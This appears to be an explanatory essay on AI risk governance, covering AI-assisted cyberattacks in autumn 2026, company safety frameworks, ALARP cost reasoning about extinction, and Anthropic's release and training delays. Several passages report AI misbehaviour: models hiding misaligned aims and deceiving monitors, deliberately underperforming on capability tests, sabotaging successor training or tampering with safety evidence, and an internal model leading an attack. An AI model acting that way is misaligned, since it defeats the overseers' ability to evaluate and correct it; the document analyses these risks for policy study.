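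That control may still slow the spread of dangerous skills. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 could have been weak at hacking because it learned largely from the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. An American official had accused Moonshot of copying Claude in this way. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's filters also delayed a competitor's model in gaining the skill and gave defenders more time.

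Much of this disagreement is about timing. A developer can give defenders access first, publish the weights later, and still provide most of the benefits of openness. Bernardi and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release. It also fits Wildavsky's advice, quoted by Short, to "sample the unknown in small doses", because the developer can stop if the first stage goes badly. However, small organisations have to wait longer for a tool that criminals may get by other means.

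### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the methods weren't new. The agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

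Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times as many per day. Officials and experts suspect AI in many of these cases and may be right, but the number of reports doesn't show how many involved AI. One break-in can also lead to many reports if it affects companies that share a supplier. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

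Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights can't have caused the rise in September and October, because Moonshot hadn't published them yet. Other open models and resold access both contributed, so the events of that autumn don't clearly support either side of the argument about openness.

The British finding is partly good news for adaptation, because the defences already exist and mostly work. But many organisations hadn't adopted them, even though security agencies had recommended them for years. Project Glasswing may have removed thousands of unknown flaws from important software and still have done little for these victims, who were vulnerable because they hadn't taken ordinary precautions.

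The number of attacks matters even to a careful organisation. As with the sandboxes, ten times as many attempts mean about ten times as many break-ins if the defences stay the same. The organisation's backups and recovery plans then have to work about ten times as often, and cyber insurers already don't cover some of the largest losses.

The harm also falls on people who had no say. A patient whose operation is cancelled because criminals have locked the hospital's computers chose neither the hospital's software nor the developer's release date. This is Short's complaint about fairness, and it applies even if the total harm to society is lower.

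### A secret with a deadline

Defenders sometimes know about a weakness but can't repair it quickly. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had made their discoveries separately and had told the American government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

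The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies will move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned. The National Security Agency had, three days before, told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and that it concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

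Withholding the method is a form of prevention, and it makes sense here because a lasting replacement already exists and people need time to install it. Publishing the method would let other mathematicians check it, but it would also help attackers, and nobody could take it back.

Nobody knows how much time this gives defenders. Two companies made discoveries of this kind at about the same time, so a third with similar models could well make one too, and might not announce it. Other researchers also learn from the announcement that there is something to find. But the companies had to say something, because organisations are unlikely to pay for an urgent replacement without knowing why they need it.

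Replacing the algorithms may not protect old secrets either. If one of the weaknesses lets someone read encrypted messages, a spy who recorded some in 2025 could read them in 2028, even if everyone had switched to the new standards by then.

### Why biological threats may differ

The argument for adaptation is weaker for biological weapons, mainly because people are harder to repair than computers. A software company can send a fix to a million machines in a day, and a firm with good backups can restore its files. By contrast, regulators first approved thoroughly tested covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. That was exceptionally fast, but millions of people had already caught the disease.

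An infection can also grow during the delay. If cases double every three days, a one-month delay multiplies them by about 1,000 and a two-month delay by about a million. Computer worms can spread even faster, but a company can disconnect its machines and rebuild them. An outbreak is close to the situation in which Wildavsky and Weiner wanted anticipation, and that is why Marchant and Stevens made an exception for modified viruses.

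Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the danger is real but see no need to restrict AI because of it. They argue that information about biological weapons is already online, and that existing defenses against bioterrorism, such as restricting dangerous materials and equipment, will also work against terrorists who use AI. They have a good point about materials, because someone making a virus needs a laboratory, supplies and practical skill, which gives governments more chances to intervene than they have with a hacker, who needs only a computer. Bernardi and colleagues note that restricting what a model knows about viruses could also hinder students and scientists who study diseases.

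But restricting materials is a form of prevention, because it has to stop the attack before it starts. If AI lets more people try, suppliers have to catch more dangerous orders, and even a careful supplier becomes more likely to miss one. The victim of a software attack might be able to restore a backup, but once a contagious virus is released, the remaining defences would be hospitals, quarantine and a vaccine that might not exist yet.

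## AI companies' safety frameworks and harm with no known ceiling

Companies that build frontier models mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to use. At least twelve have published safety frameworks, which set out the rules they mean to follow. These frameworks deal with catastrophes, such as someone making a biological weapon with a model's help or a model escaping its developer's control. A company usually names a capability that would make a model dangerous and tests whether the model has it. If it does, the company adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

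### How a company decides

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. A model crosses one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Another concerns AI that speeds up AI research so much that one year brings progress that would otherwise have taken two.

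For weapons, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass the filters, and protection against theft of the model. It publishes a report every three to six months on the risk that remains with its safeguards in place and whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision.

Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since a rewrite in February 2026, it has promised to delay only in certain situations. If it clearly leads its competitors, it will hold back a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will hold back its own model until its safeguards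 are as good. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" a pause. It reasons that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones may set the pace of AI development.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or hacking, and during development too for a model with "Critical" capability. OpenAI may adjust these requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company releases a model that has reached one of its "critical capability levels" only after a company body accepts a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2025, DeepMind extended these reviews to some large-scale internal use.

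The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to set out in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to allow a safety margin. They may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Each company proposes its own criteria and defends them to the regulator, whereas in Britain HSE itself publishes the yearly chance of death above which it won't tolerate a risk.

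### Which safeguards limit the harm

Most of the safeguards in Anthropic's policy come before the event at the centre of the bowtie, if that event is taken to be a model giving a criminal dangerous help or beginning to attempt serious damage itself.

| Safeguard | Type |
|---|---|
| Training the model to behave well | Prevention |
| Filters that block dangerous requests | Prevention |
| Security against theft of the model | Prevention |
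| Restricting what a model can reach inside the company | Mitigation |
| Monitoring that stops a misbehaving model | Mitigation |
| Helping governments detect and respond to a biological attack | Mitigation |

An AI company can do little itself to limit the harm from weapons, because closing a criminal's account doesn't erase what the criminal has learned.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, classify these safeguards differently, listing restrictions on users and guardrails on the model as ways to reduce the severity of consequences. That is right if the central event is the creation of a dangerous capability. But if the event is misuse, guardrails only make it less likely, and a criminal who gets past them can do as much harm as he could without them.

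Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues separately that misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) is unlikely and that its harm would be limited. The company considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if it knows about the misalignment or if the misalignment appears only in some contexts. It considers mitigation only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is hidden and affects the model's behaviour everywhere. For that case, it relies mainly on prevention, arguing that severe misalignment of this kind is "very unlikely". The weaker claim about mitigation makes sense, since a model that hides its aims might also deceive the people and software monitoring it.

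### Scores from 8 to 34 percent

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

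Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 percent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting each other's practices.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
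| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

The benchmark is demanding for a young industry, and the scores involve judgement. They also measure what companies have written down, so a company would get credit for good promises it ignores but not for good habits it hasn't documented. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the study first appeared.

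Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. A company that states no limit still has one in practice, because at some point it stops adding safeguards. But outsiders can't easily see where that point is, or whether it moves when a competitor releases something better. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but violations are hard to establish when the framework's commitments are vague.

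### A loss without a known limit

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that frontier AI differs from most human projects because nobody knows how bad the worst outcome could be. A bridge collapse may kill people, but not a billion of them, and the bridge's builders can estimate the worst case reasonably well. AI developers themselves talk about human extinction, though they disagree about when or how it might happen.

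Collman and colleagues reviewed five frameworks from 2023 to early 2025 and found that none stated an acceptable level of residual risk. They wanted companies to estimate the total risk, including the risk from dangers nobody has thought of, and to stop when that risk exceeded the expected benefits. They also believe that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster at the current level of understanding. Many developers would dispute this, but companies that disagree should still give people an estimate of the total risk.

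Feakins and colleagues raise the related problem that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, its severity "would appear to be infinite". They propose reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) as the remedy, since this lets a company deploy a system once further safeguards would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

Harm with an unknown limit is a different problem from infinite harm. If the worst outcome is the death of everyone now alive, the loss is enormous but finite, so analysts can at least begin the British calculation.

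### Putting a price on extinction

HSE values preventing one death at about £1 million. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, the loss from extinction would be valued at £8 quadrillion, or roughly a hundred times what the world produces in a year. A safeguard that removes a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is therefore worth £8 billion. At a disproportion factor of 10, a company could refuse the safeguard only if it cost more than £80 billion. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. A company might have to spend a sum of that order on one safeguard.

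| Chance of extinction removed | Value at £1 million a life | Most a company might have to spend, at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £8 trillion | £80 trillion |
| 1 in a million | £8 billion | £80 billion |
| 1 in a billion | £8 million | £80 million |

The benefit of a delay can be calculated, but nobody knows which probability of extinction to use. Suppose postponing a model would cost a company £5 billion. If the delay removes a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the benefit exceeds the cost and the company has to accept the delay. If the chance is one in a billion, the cost is 625 times the benefit and the company can refuse. HSE usually worries about errors of a factor of ten, but here two reasonable people could differ by a factor of a thousand, with no possible test to settle who was right.

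If severity is infinite, the expected loss is infinite too, however small the chance of catastrophe, as long as it is above zero. A safeguard that cuts that chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million still leaves an infinite expected loss, and its benefit, infinity minus infinity, is undefined. The company therefore can't show that any safeguard costs too much, or rank an excellent safeguard above a feeble one. Cancelling the model doesn't solve the problem either, because a rival's model or an asteroid may also have some chance of causing the same catastrophe, which would keep the expected loss infinite.

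ALARP therefore can't solve the problem of infinite severity, because its cost test can only compare the cost with a finite risk. Feakins and colleagues may mean the wider British process, in which most decisions involve no such calculation because the operator follows recognised good practice. But as they point out, frontier AI doesn't yet have the established standards on which other industries base their safety requirements.

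### The intolerable band

HSE also has a top risk band, where an operator has to reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. Such a limit can work without putting a monetary value on extinction, but someone has to decide where to set it.

Oddly, HSE's limits for individuals would put a one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction at the edge of what HSE calls broadly acceptable, because each person's yearly risk of dying from it would be one in a million. The same chance of extinction means an expected 8,000 deaths a year, and extinction would kill everyone at once, leaving nobody to recover.

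In a separate guideline for accidents with many victims, HSE's 2001 policy document suggested that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single site should be intolerable if it was expected more than once in 5,000 years. HSE didn't intend this for the whole of humanity, but we can extend it in proportion. Extinction would kill 160 million times as many people, so it would have to happen no more than once in 800 billion years. No company could demonstrate a risk that low, given that Bridges and colleagues already distrust calculated risks below 1 in 10,000 a year.

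A more practical rule would put the burden of proof on the developer, as Edwards v National Coal Board put it on the mine owner. The developer could not use the model until it had made a convincing case that the model wouldn't cause a catastrophe. This is close to what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry, with outside bodies judging whether each developer's argument is good enough. However, Anthropic won't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

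### Weld inspection, where the method works

The trouble that extinction causes for ALARP doesn't arise with every use of AI. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for HSE, used similar reasoning in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* to decide whether an AI model should inspect welds. The model uses X-ray images to classify each weld as sound, cracked, porous (containing gas bubbles) or not fully joined.

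They assumed that an inspector charges £350 an image and never makes a mistake, which made the comparison as hard as possible for the AI. They also assumed that about three-quarters of failures are minor, costing around £50,000, and that the rest are major, averaging £240,000, for an overall average of just under £100,000. They set the cost of a missed crack at half that of a missed joining fault, and the cost of missed porosity at a tenth.

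In a test on 246 images, the model called 2 of 64 cracked welds sound. Multiplying that rate by the cost gives an expected loss of about £1,500 per cracked weld. It also called 7 of 45 porous welds sound. It made this mistake five times as often, but each one costs a fifth as much, so the expected loss is again about £1,500. For sound welds, false alarms cost only about £40 each on average, far less than an inspector. (These are simple averages. Di Francesco and colleagues also allowed for uncertainty in the error rates.)

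The best choice therefore depends on how many welds are faulty. They considered a combined method, in which an inspector checks any weld that the model classifies as cracked or not fully joined. If cracks were the only defect, the combined method became the better choice once more than about 87 percent of the welds were sound.

An engineer could dispute any of these numbers, collect more images and calculate again. One weld's failure doesn't change how much harm the next failure would do, and people could still learn from even the worst failure. AI systems with narrow jobs often have these advantages, so a company can reasonably use ALARP to decide how much checking those systems need.

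### Are the extreme scenarios too speculative?

A developer could object that nobody should spend billions because of a number in a table. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases to count, and forecasters have no tested theory from which to derive the estimates. If any imaginable catastrophe can justify £80 billion of spending, imagined dangers could also use up the money that society needs for dangers it actually faces, as Wildavsky warned.

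This objection is a strong reason not to treat the calculation as precise, but a much weaker reason to ignore the risk, because an estimate too unreliable to justify a safeguard is also too unreliable to show that the safeguard is unnecessary. Collman and colleagues still want companies to publish their numbers, even if these are guesses, and revise them as they learn more. They expect people to criticize the numbers, and think this is the main reason to publish them.

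Capability thresholds let developers act without estimating the chance of extinction. A model that can't design a virus can't supply a terrorist with the design, so its inability limits the harm roughly as a battery's fixed energy limits a fire. Anthropic accepts that an early argument for safety may rest largely on what a model can't do. But developers are working hard to remove such inabilities, and a model that fails a test may still have the skill. Collman and colleagues stress that tests show only the least a model can do, and that a capable model may deliberately do badly on them.

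### Keeping a model inside the company

By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills (2026), drawing on more than two dozen sources, reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some also questioned whether to train new models at all.

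Using a model only internally stops criminals from asking it for help and keeps the number of users small enough for the company to know who they are. This protection depends on security, though, because a thief who copied the model would have it without any filters.

Keeping a model internal offers much less protection against a model that misbehaves on its own. Anthropic expects the danger of sabotage by AI to apply first to systems that AI companies use heavily themselves. Such a system could influence how the company trains its successors and tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether it is safe. Internal tools may also have fewer restrictions than public products. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was internal.

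An internal model can also help build the next one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. The company based this on the models it expected to have. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model probably didn't meet the threshold. If the expectation is right, a company that stops releasing models could still become much better at making dangerous ones, while outsiders would know less about what to prepare for.

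An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's answer is more convincing on this point, because keeping a model internal limits misuse by outsiders but still leaves a misaligned model running on the computers where it could do the most lasting damage.

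### Delaying the training

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and wrote that no incident had prompted the delay (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

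Delaying training is prevention, and it acts earlier than keeping a finished model internal. Nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist yet, and it can't sabotage anything, but this protection ends when training starts.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and forecasters expect this to matter more if the company continues it.

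| Measure | Forecast effect |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| Waiting 14 days with every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and superintelligence 37 days later |
| Waiting 60 days with every new model | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

The figures for superintelligence come from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They used the AI Futures Project's model too, so their results aren't independent confirmation. They explain that a wait sets a company back only a little because its researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

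These forecasts leave out some of the benefit. If Anthropic uses the six weeks well, its next model will be harder to steal and better aligned, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. That depends on whether six weeks is enough for the work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost indescribably inadequate, and has called for stopping altogether. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China.

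Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small", though never zero. He rejects a full stop partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The British calculation can take this into account. Suppose stopping would remove a 3-in-a-million chance of extinction from Anthropic's own models but add a 2-in-a-million chance by leaving the lead to a less careful rival. The net reduction of one in a million would still be worth £8 billion. If the rival would add 4 in a million instead, stopping would make extinction more likely.

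Every developer can make a similar estimate about its rivals, and if they all do, none of them stops. Stelling and colleagues warned that companies that measure their risk against competitors' could weaken their standards together. When such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires approval from its board and from a separate trust that helps oversee the company, but neither has authority over the rival.
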